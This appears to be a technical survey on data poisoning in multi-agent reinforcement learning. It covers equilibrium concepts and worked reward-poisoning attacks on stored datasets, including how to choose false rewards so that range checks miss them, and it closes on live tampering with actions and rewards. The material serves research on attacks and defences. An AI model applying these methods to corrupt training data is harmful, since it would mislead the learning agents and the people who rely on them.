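# Data poisoning attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning and trust-score defences

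## Learning in games and what counts as poisoned data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, such as cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse or trading programs in a market. They learn from data that record what someone did in a situation and what reward followed. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these data, by an outsider or a participant, so that the agents learn what the attacker wants. One kind of defence rates sources or records with trust scores, and the learner gives less weight to those that score badly.

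### From one agent to a Markov game

A single agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state (for example, the position of a car and the colour of the traffic light), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. The Q-function gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a particular action in a state and follows its policy afterwards.

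With several agents, the reward of each depends on what all of them do. The standard model is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities with which one state follows another, and a separate reward function for each agent. The agents choose simultaneously, and their choices together make up the joint action. For games with a fixed number of steps, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the Q-value of agent i as

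Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′)

Here s is the state, a is the joint action and Rᵢ is the average reward of agent i. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and Vᵢ(s′) is the total reward agent i can expect from s′ onwards. At the last step the Q-value is just Rᵢ, and one can compute the earlier Q-values by working backwards. Poison spreads backwards in the same way, because a false reward at a late step enters Vᵢ and distorts every earlier decision that could lead to that step.

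The reward functions can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and competition, as Liu and Lai (2023) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

### Equilibria on one payoff table

A single agent can look for the policy with the highest value. With several agents, there is generally no single best policy to find, because the best policy for each depends on the policies of the others. They look for an equilibrium instead. There are several kinds of equilibrium, and the game of chicken shows the ones that matter here. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

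| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is a policy that earns it the most, given the other agents' policies. If Column swerves, Row's best response is to go straight, which earns Row 7 rather than 6. If Column goes straight, Row's best response is to swerve, which earns Row 2 rather than 0.

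In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing policy alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67 on average. Mutual swerving gives the highest total but is not an equilibrium, since each driver could earn 1 more by going straight. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, add up these possible gains and call the sum the Nash gap. It is 2 for mutual swerving and 0 at any Nash equilibrium, so it is a convenient measure of how much damage corrupted data have done.

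In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent would gain by ignoring the signal and committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose a mediator tells both drivers to swerve half of the time, and otherwise tells one to swerve and the other to go straight, with each driver equally likely to be the one who swerves. A driver who obeys has an expected payoff of 5.25. Always going straight also yields 5.25 on average, and always swerving yields 5, so neither driver gains by ignoring the mediator.

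Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this looser condition, but so do many other outcomes, and learning often ends at one of those. If each agent uses a no-regret algorithm, one whose average shortfall against the best fixed action vanishes over time, then joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that no such result holds for Nash equilibria outside special classes of games. This makes the attacker's job harder. Liu and Lai observe that making a target policy look like the only Nash equilibrium is not enough, because existing algorithms may settle on an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that never uses the target.

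In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's choice is best whatever the others do. Chicken has no such equilibrium, but changing one payoff per driver in the table can create one. If the table showed 3 instead of 0 for each driver in a crash, going straight would be better whether the other driver swerved (7 against 6) or went straight (3 against 2), so both would go straight. If it showed 5 instead of 7 for going straight while the other driver swerves, swerving would be better in both cases (6 against 5, and 2 against 0).

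This kind of equilibrium is the most attractive to an attacker because it works without any assumption about how the agents predict each other. In Wu and colleagues' work on reward poisoning, the attacker aims for a strict version, in which the target action is better by at least a small margin. Such an equilibrium is unique if it exists. The attacker then needs to assume little more than that learners avoid actions that are worse in every case.

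### Four ways to get data, and who can corrupt each

In offline learning, the agents learn from a stored dataset of past play and can't collect more. Each record holds a state, a joint action and the rewards. Agents may not all see the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues concentrate on agents that see everyone's actions but only their own rewards, which is natural if rewards are private. Anyone with write access can corrupt the dataset, whether they logged the play, store the data, contributed to it or broke in.

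How much a learner can learn from a file, whether true or false, depends on the file's coverage, meaning how well it represents the states and joint actions that matter for finding an equilibrium. In chicken, a file has full coverage if all four cells of the table appear in its records. Nika and colleagues also study unilateral coverage, which requires only an equilibrium and any outcome that one agent could bring about by deviating from it alone. For the equilibrium in which Row goes straight and Column swerves, the file could omit the cell where Row swerves and Column goes straight, because reaching it requires both players to change their actions.

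**Live interaction.** In online learning, the agents act, observe the results and update their policies as they go. In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker sits between the agents and the environment. It can replace an action before it reaches the environment and a reward before it reaches the agent, and the agents have no information that an attacker is present. Someone who had compromised a simulator, sensor or network link might be able to do this.

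A participant can also do harm without altering anyone's records, by behaving so that the others learn the wrong lesson from their own accurate records. Many online learners keep past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly draw examples from it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) lists injecting corrupted transitions into that buffer as another method of attack. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, describe how systems that train all agents in one place may share parameters between them or use a single critic, a network that estimates values for all the agents. One agent's bad experience can then affect the rest without any message passing between them.

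In federated reinforcement learning, each agent keeps its experience to itself, computes a policy update from it, and sends the update to a server, which combines the updates and sends back a shared policy. A dishonest agent can corrupt its own data and correctly compute an update from them, or it can fabricate the update directly. In its terminology for attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. The server receives an update in both cases and never sees the data behind it, so a defence at the server has to handle both attacks. Whoever controls the server can corrupt every agent's policy at once.

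**Direct exchange between peers.** Agents can also share parameters, value estimates or experience directly with their neighbours, without a server, and each neighbour combines what it receives with its own. Any neighbour can send bad data, and so can someone who controls the link between two honest neighbours. A Byzantine agent is a participant that may behave arbitrarily, through fault or malice. In a peer network, it can send different data to different neighbours, none of which sees the whole exchange, and each neighbour may pass on what it absorbs.

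### What the attacker changes, knows and may spend

The simplest target is the reward, as in the crash recorded with a reward of 3. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists two more from the earlier literature, actions and transitions. In action poisoning, an agent decides to swerve, but the attacker passes "straight" to the environment, and the agent records the resulting crash as a consequence of swerving. Transition poisoning changes which state appears to follow which, so the agent will misjudge where its actions lead even if every reward in the data is true.

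Some agents learn from people's preferences instead of rewards. In the setting Nika and colleagues study, each record contains two trajectories (complete sequences of states and joint actions) and a label for each agent marking which trajectory is better for it. They assume that a label favours trajectory τ over τ′ with probability σ(R − R′), where R and R′ are the agent's total rewards on τ and τ′, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An attacker can flip the labels or replace whole trajectories.

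Researchers also classify attackers by how much they know. NIST uses "white box" for full knowledge of the learning system, including its training data and architecture, "black box" for little or no knowledge, and "grey box" for anything in between. Work on games can use these terms differently, so results for "black-box attacks" in different papers may be hard to compare. In Liu and Lai's work, a white-box attacker knows the Markov game. A grey-box attacker knows neither the game nor the agents' algorithms but has a target policy. A black-box attacker has no target policy either, only its own reward function to maximise.

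A companion work, *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), models an attacker who does not know exactly how the victims learn. The attacker considers a set of games that the victims might plausibly infer from the poisoned data, and succeeds if the target is the only Nash equilibrium in every one of them.

Every theory of poisoning also needs a limit on the attacker, since someone who can rewrite everything can teach anything. There are three common limits, and they are not interchangeable:

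- A corruption fraction ε caps the number of records but not the size of the changes. Nika and colleagues let the attacker inspect the clean data first and then alter up to a fraction ε of it in any way, with ε below one half. At ε = 0.01 and 1,000 records, that means ten records with arbitrary content.
- An attack cost caps the total amount of change but not the number of records. For a stored file it is typically the sum of all absolute changes to rewards. With a budget of 10 an attacker could shift one reward by 10, or a thousand rewards by 0.01 each. Liu and Lai add one unit for every replaced action.
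- A bound of f bad participants out of n caps the number of sources. Three out of thirty is a tenth of the data only if everyone contributes equally, and an attacker who can produce data cheaply has no reason to contribute equally.

### Noise, honest differences and interference after training

Honest data also contain errors, because rewards vary by chance, sensors fail and people mislabel things. In the preference model above, a trajectory that is better by 2 units of reward still gets the "wrong" label about 12 per cent of the time, so a flipped label on its own is no evidence of an attack.

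The difference shows up in the aggregate. Chance errors cancel out as data accumulate, and the usual margin of error on an estimated reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of relevant records. Poison at a constant fraction does not cancel. If an attacker writes 30 into one in ten of the crash records in chicken, the average payoff for a crash rises from 0 to 3, which is enough to make going straight dominant. It makes no difference whether the file holds a hundred crashes or a million. (An attacker who has to keep rewards within a known range would need more records.)

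Honest differences between agents are harder to distinguish from poisoned data because they do not cancel out either. When Row goes straight and Column swerves, Row truthfully reports a reward of 7 and Column a reward of 2. Agents with different tasks, sensors or surroundings will send a server updates that point in different directions. Even a single agent's records can seem to contradict each other, because the reward for swerving is 6 while the other driver swerves and 2 once the other driver has learned to go straight. More generally, Standen and colleagues note that when agents learn independently, the environment appears to each of them to change as the others update their policies.

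Much of the research on attacks in multi-agent learning concerns interference after training, which is separate from data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Standen and colleagues, ACM Computing Surveys, 2025) is the most useful overview of this research. It covers 57 papers and sorts attacks by their route: the attacker alters actions, observations or messages between agents, sends malicious messages of its own, or acts to create situations that the victims handle badly. In all of these attacks, the policies are already fixed. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) is a recent example in which the attacker chooses which victims and which messages to disturb. Its methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested.

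Replacing an action counts as poisoning if an agent updates its policy from the result; otherwise it is interference. Interference stops once someone closes the channel, but a poisoned policy stays poisoned until someone retrains it. The distinction is less clear for agents that never stop learning, because anything that disturbs them also becomes training data. Backdoor attacks have elements of both, since the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later sets it off with a trigger. They count as poisoning here because the trigger would do nothing without the corrupted training.

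### The planner who edits rewards

So far the definition rests on a deliberate change to training data, but people also make such changes to help the agents. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studies a planner that watches two learners play and gives each of them extra rewards or punishments. The planner works out how these would alter each learner's next update, then chooses them to raise the sum of the original rewards, minus a penalty for using them.

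The experiments covered chicken and two other social dilemmas, games in which agents have a reason to defect even though mutual cooperation would serve them better. The learners cooperated with high probability when the planner was present, but did not reach mutual cooperation in any of the three games without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which takes less intervention once defection is rare. The total rewards and punishments it had to give fell towards zero. In some games, cooperation continued after the planner was removed.

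Such planners are needed because independent learning often leads to mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives, as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner resets the incentives every season based on noisy observations of earlier play.

Mathematically, this is the attacker's problem of steering the learners to a chosen outcome with as little intervention as possible. In the chicken table, lowering 7 to 5 for both drivers changes the payoffs by 4 in total and leads them to swerve, for a true payoff of 6 each. Raising 0 to 3 for both changes the payoffs by 6 in total and leads them to crash, for a true payoff of 0 each. Wu and colleagues say that a benevolent party could use their reward-poisoning method to improve social welfare.

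In games, whether the data are true is a better criterion for poisoning than whether they harm the agents, because a change that hurts one agent often benefits another. The planner of Baumann and colleagues actually hands out the rewards, so a driver who learns that going straight yields a reward of 5 has learned a fact about the game, at least while the planner keeps giving those rewards. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish a mechanism designer, who changes the game, from their attacker, who changes the data from which learners infer the game.

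A planner might also quietly edit a stored file for everyone's good. The drivers would learn to swerve, but the true payoff for going straight would still be 7, so any driver that found out would gain by deviating. Whether the edit is poisoning seems to depend on whether the people who rely on the agents agreed to it. With their agreement, it is a design choice, though perhaps a fragile one. Data poisoning, then, is a deliberate change to training data without the authority of those who rely on the result, even if whoever makes the change means well. A detector that looks only at the data cannot tell an authorised planner from an attacker who makes the same edit.

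A trust score is a number that estimates how reliable a source, record or message is. It is meant to use information beyond a single record, such as the source's past conduct, its agreement with others or a comparison with checked data. The learner or server multiplies each contribution by its score, or drops contributions that score too low. The aim is to limit the influence of bad data without excluding honest agents whose reward or place in the environment is unusual. Trust scores are easiest to set up where sources have identities and come back repeatedly, as in federated learning or among peers. If a stored file does not show who supplied each record, the defence can rate only the records themselves.

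## Changing rewards in a stored dataset to install a false equilibrium

A stored dataset is the simplest setting for poisoning in games because the attacker makes all its changes before learning starts and the learners cannot collect new data to check them. In the reward-poisoning attack of Wu and colleagues, the attacker can change any reward in the dataset but not the states, actions or transitions. It picks a joint target policy, which need not be an equilibrium of the real game, and looks for the smallest total change in rewards that will make the agents learn it.

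The attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learners use, so it tries to make the target a strict dominant-strategy equilibrium of the game that the file describes. For every agent i, at every step and in every state s, the target action must beat each alternative by a margin ι, against every combination of the other agents' actions:

Qᵢ(s, target action, others' actions) ≥ Qᵢ(s, alternative, others' actions) + ι

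The attacker can make the margin as small as they like, but it must be above zero, because at zero two actions could tie and a learner might pick either.

### A prisoner's dilemma, step by step

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting is dominant in the real game. Suppose the dataset holds 100 accurate records of each of the four joint actions, and the attacker wants both players to learn to cooperate, with a margin of 0.1.

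For each action of the other player, the attacker computes how far the reward for cooperating falls short of the reward for defecting plus the margin. Wu and colleagues call this shortfall the dominance gap. The table below shows the gaps for one player, and its last column is for a more cautious learner discussed later.

| The other player | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Dominance gap | Gap with uncertainty of 0.2 |
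|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 5 | 5 − 3 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 2.5 |
| defects | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The game is symmetric, so the two players' gaps add up to 6.4. Moving the average reward of 100 records by 1 takes a total change of 100, so the smallest attack that works requires a total change of 640.

There are several ways to spend it. The attacker could lower the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2.9 and raise the cooperator's reward in the same records from 0 to 1.1. The learners would then infer this game:

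| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.1, 2.9 |
| Row defects | 2.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

In the altered dataset, the reward for cooperating is 0.1 higher than the reward for defecting in every comparison. The reward for mutual cooperation is still the true value of 3, so agents that learn to cooperate will receive the reward recorded in the dataset. Their experience would contradict the dataset only if one of them defected.

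That version changes 200 of the 400 records. But only the averages matter, so the attacker could also write 0 for the defector in 42 of the 100 records and 5 for the cooperator in 22 of those same 42. The averages are again 2.9 and 1.1 and the cost is again 640, but only 84 records have changed, and every false reward is a number that also occurs in honest records. A check for rewards outside the normal range would find nothing. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, study a designer who changes the payoffs of a game itself and may use only a finite set of values, such as grades or star ratings. They prove that two different values are enough to create a dominant-strategy equilibrium at any target, and point out that an attack confined to the usual values can be hard to detect. (In this file, a defender who knew that payoffs never vary would notice that the same joint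 action sometimes pays 5 and sometimes 0. With noisy rewards, that would be much less obvious.)

### Learners that allow for uncertainty

Many offline algorithms treat an average reward as an estimate and allow for error. Wu and colleagues model this with confidence intervals: the learner regards any mean reward within ρ of the recorded average as plausible. The attacker must therefore make the lowest plausible reward for the target action exceed the highest plausible reward for every alternative, which adds 2ρ to each gap. With ρ = 0.2, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma become 2.5 and 1.5. They add up to 4.0 per player and 8.0 for both, so the total reward change over 100 records is 800.

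An uncertainty of 0.2 is optimistic for a file of this size. A standard formula for the half-width is

ρ = 2b · √( log(H|S||A| / δ) / N )

where rewards lie between −b and b, H is the number of steps, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions, N the number of records of the joint action in question, and δ the accepted probability of error. With b = 5 and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 2.1 at 100 records, and the attack costs roughly 2,300. Getting ρ down to 0.2 would take about 11,000 records of each joint action. So caution on the learner's part makes the attack more than three times as expensive here, but doesn't stop it.

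In a game with several steps, the learner is also unsure about the transitions. A game is plausible if all its rewards and transition probabilities lie within their confidence sets, and there are infinitely many such games. The attacker handles them all at once by computing a lower and an upper bound on every Q-value, starting from the last step. At the last step, the bounds are just the ends of the reward interval. At each earlier step:

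- lower bound = lowest plausible reward + lowest plausible expectation of the next step's lower bound
- upper bound = highest plausible reward + highest plausible expectation of the next step's upper bound

The next step's bounds are those for the target actions, because the attack has already made the target dominant from that step on. The attacker requires the lower bound for the target action to exceed the upper bound for every alternative by ι, at every step and in every state. If this holds, the target is the unique dominant-strategy equilibrium of every plausible game, so it doesn't matter which one a learner settles on.

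Finding the attack that changes the rewards least is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves these efficiently. The unknowns are the false rewards, and each average is linear in them because it is a sum of rewards divided by a fixed number of records. The widths of the intervals depend only on how often each joint action occurs. The attacker leaves these counts and the estimated transitions unchanged. The only difficulty is the search for the most and least favourable transitions inside the bounds. Wu and colleagues replace each search with its dual, an equivalent linear problem that can be included among the other constraints.

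### Attacking the learners together

An attacker could instead apply an existing single-agent poisoning method to each learner in turn. Wu and colleagues use the following game to show that this can waste effort.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both players to choose action 1. This action is already dominant for Row, who earns 3 rather than 2 if Column plays 1, and 1 rather than 0 if Column plays 2. The same holds for Column, so the attacker does not need to change any rewards.

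A single-agent method ignores the other player's action, so it treats action 1 as earning Row sometimes 3 and sometimes 1, and action 2 as earning sometimes 2 and sometimes 0. Suppose the dataset has 10 records of each joint action in which the players match and 90 of each in which they differ. Action 1 then averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8, even though action 1 is already dominant. To put action 1 ahead by 0.1, the attacker would have to raise its average by 0.7 over 100 records. The reward changes would add up to 70 per learner, or 140 in total.

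Whether the attacker can leave the rewards unchanged depends on what the learners observe. If Row ignored Column's actions, it would learn action 2 from this dataset, and an attacker who changed nothing would fail. The guarantee covers learners that observe the joint action and their own rewards.

### Coverage and feasibility

The attacker can change rewards but cannot add records, so it has no control over a joint action missing from the dataset. With no data on that action, a learner may treat any reward up to the maximum, b, as plausible. The target action would then need a guaranteed reward above b, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one joint action is missing in some state at some step, no attack of this kind works against some learners. Their main results therefore assume that the dataset includes every joint action in every state at every step.

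Coverage alone is not enough if the records are too few. The attack is feasible if

ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for every step, state and joint action. In a game with one step, the most the attacker can do is set all rewards for the target action to b and all others to −b, which puts them 2b apart, and uncertainty takes away ρ at each end. In longer games, uncertainty about later rewards accumulates. For a tiny margin and the formula for ρ above, the condition comes to about (H + 1)² · log(H|S||A|/δ) records of each joint action, in each state and at each step. For the prisoner's dilemma that is 18 records per joint action. A game with ten steps, 100 states and four joint actions needs about 1,400, or more than five million in all. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so an attack may succeed with less.

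This result is awkward for defenders because an honest learner also benefits from a large, varied dataset. Datasets logged by competent agents often lack most of the bad joint actions, which gives some protection against this attack.

### What the attack costs

In a one-step game, the smallest total change to the rewards that installs the false equilibrium is between N_min · Δ and N_max · Δ. Here N_min and N_max are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any joint action, and Δ is the sum of all dominance gaps, plus a small correction where rewards reach the limits of their range. In the prisoner's dilemma, N_min and N_max are both 100, so the smallest total change is 640.

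For games with several steps, the general lower bound on how much the attacker must edit is only the amount needed to poison the last step. Earlier steps may need little or no editing, because false rewards at late steps also change the Q-values of earlier ones. But if the data are so uncertain that the next state at every step could be uniformly random whatever the agents do, the attacker must edit at least as much as the total needed to poison each step separately.

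The cost can be zero, as in the table above. In the worst case, every agent earns −b for the target action and b for anything else. With n agents and A actions each, the cost is then at least

N_min · H · |S| · n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · (2b + 2ρ + ι)

The factor Aⁿ⁻¹ is the number of combinations of the other agents' actions, and the target action has to be the agent's best choice against each one. With two actions per agent, n · Aⁿ⁻¹ is 4 for two agents and 5,120 for ten. Wu and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to how little they assume about the learners.

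The exponential growth in the total change protects the learners less than it seems to, because a file with full coverage must contain all Aⁿ joint actions and so grows exponentially too. If each joint action appears equally often, the average change per recorded reward in this worst case is about (2b + 2ρ + ι)/A, however many agents there are. The growth matters to an attacker with a fixed total budget, but hardly matters to one who can run a script over the whole file.

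### Asking only for a unique Nash equilibrium

In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium*, Wu and colleagues use a weaker condition than dominance, requiring only that the target be the unique Nash equilibrium of every plausible game. They consider only two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a pair of definite actions is the unique Nash equilibrium exactly when each player would do strictly worse by deviating alone, so the attacker can ignore what happens when both deviate.

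In a rock-paper-scissors example, a win pays 1 and a loss −1. The dataset has five records, one for each outcome in which at least one player chooses rock, and the attacker wants both players always to choose rock. Using a margin of 0.01, the attacker changes Row's reward for rock against paper from −1 to 0.01, and for paper against rock from 1 to −0.01. Column's rewards are the negatives of Row's. Neither player now appears to gain by switching to paper, and the total change to Row's rewards is 2.02. The dominance attack cannot work on this dataset because four of the nine joint actions are missing. If they were present, with one record each, making rock dominant would require a total change of 4.02 to Row's rewards, because rock would also have to look better than scissors against an opponent who plays paper.

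This attack requires only unilateral coverage around the target, which is much weaker than full coverage, so datasets without full coverage are also vulnerable. The reward intervals must still be narrow enough, and ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(4H) is sufficient.

Wu and colleagues also compare attack costs in matching pennies, where Row wins if both players show the same side of a coin and Column wins if they differ. With 100 records per outcome, the newer attack's average cost to install heads for both players was about 99, against 198 for the older dominance attack. Most of this difference seems to come from how the edits are counted. In a zero-sum game one number determines both players' rewards, and the newer attack edits it once, while the dominance attack edits each player's rewards separately. On this game's average payoffs, the single edit that makes heads the unique equilibrium also makes it dominant,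 so rock-paper-scissors better illustrates the saving from not requiring dominance.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a target that is the unique Nash equilibrium in every state is also the unique coarse correlated equilibrium, so Liu and Lai's objection that learners may settle on a coarse correlated equilibrium instead of the Nash equilibrium does not apply. This argument does not extend to other games. Chicken, for example, has two equilibria in which each driver would do strictly worse by deviating. A strict equilibrium is therefore not necessarily unique, and dominance is the safer goal for the attacker.

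Neither attack can install a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. Because the learners are uncertain about the rewards, the target must be the equilibrium of a whole range of plausible games, but the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium shift with any small change in the rewards. In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) consider someone who changes the rewards of a zero-sum game itself instead of the data. Such changes can therefore make some mixed policies the unique equilibrium as well.

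### When a cheap attack is impossible: a single-agent result

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set the reward for each joint action independently. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where it can't. The paper's theorem concerns a single agent and an attacker who alters rewards during live learning, so it doesn't apply to Markov games or stored datasets. The setting is a linear Markov decision process, in which d numerical features describe each state-action pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features.

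They ask whether the attacker can make the agent follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The answer comes from a convex quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard solvers can handle. It searches for false reward weights that give the target action the largest possible lead g over every alternative, subject to these conditions:

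- The lead g holds in every state that the target policy visits.
- Rewards for the target actions stay true, so the attacker pays nothing while the agent obeys.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The target is attackable if and only if the best g is positive. Otherwise the problem is intrinsically robust, meaning that a successful attack must change the rewards by a total amount proportional to T, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

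The robustness arises because the rewards for different actions depend on the same weights. Suppose a vehicle can drive at half speed or full speed, and its reward is θ times its speed, with a true θ of 0.3. The attacker wants it to drive at half speed. If the attacker leaves the reward for half speed at 0.15, θ must still be 0.3, so full speed earns 0.3. Any false θ that makes full speed look worse also changes the reward for half speed, so the attacker would have to keep altering rewards for as long as the vehicle drove at half speed.

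Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find linear features for three standard control tasks, then used the program to classify 100 of the resulting environments for each task as attackable and 100 as robust. The agent adopted the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of the attackable environments, depending on the task. The attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones. However, separate training runs on the same task could produce different features and a different classification. Robustness is therefore a property of the learned features and is not guaranteed for the original task.

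Attack cost also accumulates differently in a stored dataset. During live learning, the attacker incurs a cost only when the agent departs from the target. In a stored dataset, every record the attacker has to outweigh adds to the cost, so doubling the prisoner's dilemma data doubles it from 640 to 1,280. Shared features would presumably raise the attack cost of some targets in a stored dataset too, but this would need a separate proof, and with several agents the program would have to cover each agent's comparisons.

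### Full access, rational learners and finite states

Wu and colleagues' attacker can read the whole dataset and rewrite every reward in it. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also studies a single agent, considers developers who train on openly shared data and assumes a weaker attacker, a malicious provider or processor who can poison only part of the dataset.

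An attacker may need to control only part of the dataset. Suppose it controls 30 of the 100 records of each joint action in the prisoner's dilemma, and rewards must stay between 0 and 5. It changes its rewards for mutual cooperation to 5, raising the average from 3 to 3.6, and its rewards for defecting against a cooperator to 0, lowering the average from 5 to 3.5. Cooperating with a cooperator now looks better than defecting by 0.1. Making cooperation look better against a defector takes only 22 false records. If the attacker controlled 28 records per joint action, defecting against a cooperator would still look better. A contributor of less than a quarter of this file could not install cooperation by changing rewards alone, although one with a less ambitious target might need far fewer records.

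The rationality assumption is mild, but it requires learners to notice a difference of ι. *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies reward design for agents that may accept any policy whose value is within some tolerance of the best. The target policy must then beat the alternatives by more than that tolerance, and the permitted range of rewards limits how large this margin can be. Learners with a larger tolerance are therefore harder to steer, at least to a precise target. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 to deal with such players would cost 800, the same as an uncertainty of 0.2.

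A more serious challenge is that some learners depend less on rewards than the theory assumes. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents on datasets in which they had replaced all rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many benchmark datasets the agents still learned good policies, sometimes better than with the true rewards. Their explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic about anything the data do not cover, so the agent tries to stay within the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour was mostly sensible, the resulting policy is sensible too, whatever the rewards are.

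This is consistent with the results on games. Li and colleagues found that broad coverage can make offline learners more sensitive to wrong rewards, and Wu and colleagues prove that their attack works under full coverage. In that case every joint action appears in the data, so this kind of pessimism has nothing to penalise. The attack also accounts explicitly for pessimistic learners, through the confidence intervals. Training on a dataset that covers only good behaviour might protect a learner from false rewards quite well, but an attacker who can also change actions or remove records could undo that protection.

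The theory also uses counts of how often each joint action occurs in each state, which make sense only if states recur. A robot's joint angles or a car's exact position practically never repeat, so nearly every count would be zero or one and full coverage would fail. Learners in such settings use neural networks that generalise between similar states, so a false reward in one state also changes estimates for others, in ways the linear program does not model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their condition to continuous spaces, and *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) shows in experiments that poisoning can work on deep offline learners even if the attacker knows nothing about their algorithm. The attack finds good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then edits the rewards so that the good policies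 look bad and vice versa, within limits on the change to each record and the total change. Both results are for single agents. For games, the proofs cover only finite sets of states, and the experiments on faking a Nash equilibrium use two single-state games, rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

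## Tampering with rewards and actions while agents learn

Agents that learn live keep collecting new data, so the attacker has to keep intervening, whereas a stored dataset stays as the attacker left it. In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker sits between the agents and the environment and can replace actions, rewards or both.

### Attack cost and attack loss

The game runs for K episodes of H steps each, or T = KH steps in all, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai track the attack cost, which is the number of replaced actions plus the total size of the changes to rewards, and the attack loss, which is the number of times an agent chooses an action other than its target action.

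In this analysis, an attack is successful if the loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, and efficient if the cost does too. Both totals may still rise forever. If the loss were 10√T, the agents would depart from the target 10,000 times in the first million steps and 100,000 times in the first hundred million, so the rate of departures would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Under a successful and efficient attack, the agents therefore end up following the target nearly all the time, with hardly any further interference.

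Because the agents obey at nearly every step, an efficient attacker can rarely tamper when they do. The target must therefore look best at its true payoff, which the attacker can achieve only by making the alternatives look worse. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that the same restriction makes some single-agent problems robust.

### When changing only actions fails

In one of Liu and Lai's counterexamples, two players always receive the same reward. Each gets 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker knows these rewards and wants both players to defect.

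An attacker who can only replace actions can swap one outcome for another, but every outcome gives each agent a reward of at least 0.1. Even if the attacker turned every departure from the target into mutual defection, an agent that departed would receive 0.1, the same as one that obeyed. To make defection more rewarding than cooperation, the attacker would sometimes have to replace mutual defection with a better outcome. It would then be interfering with agents that already obey, and the total interference would grow in proportion to T. An attacker who could change rewards could avoid this by reporting a reward of 0 to any agent that cooperates.

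An attacker can succeed by changing only actions, not rewards, if every state has some joint action that is worse than the target for all agents at once. Chicken meets this condition if the target is for both drivers to swerve, because each driver then gets 6, compared with 0 in a crash. Liu and Lai's attack does nothing while both drivers swerve. If one goes straight, the attacker makes both swerve with probability 3/4 and both crash with probability 1/4, so each driver's expected payoff is 4.5. If both go straight, each outcome has probability 1/2 and the expected payoff is 3. A driver therefore gains 1.5 on average by swerving, whatever the other does.

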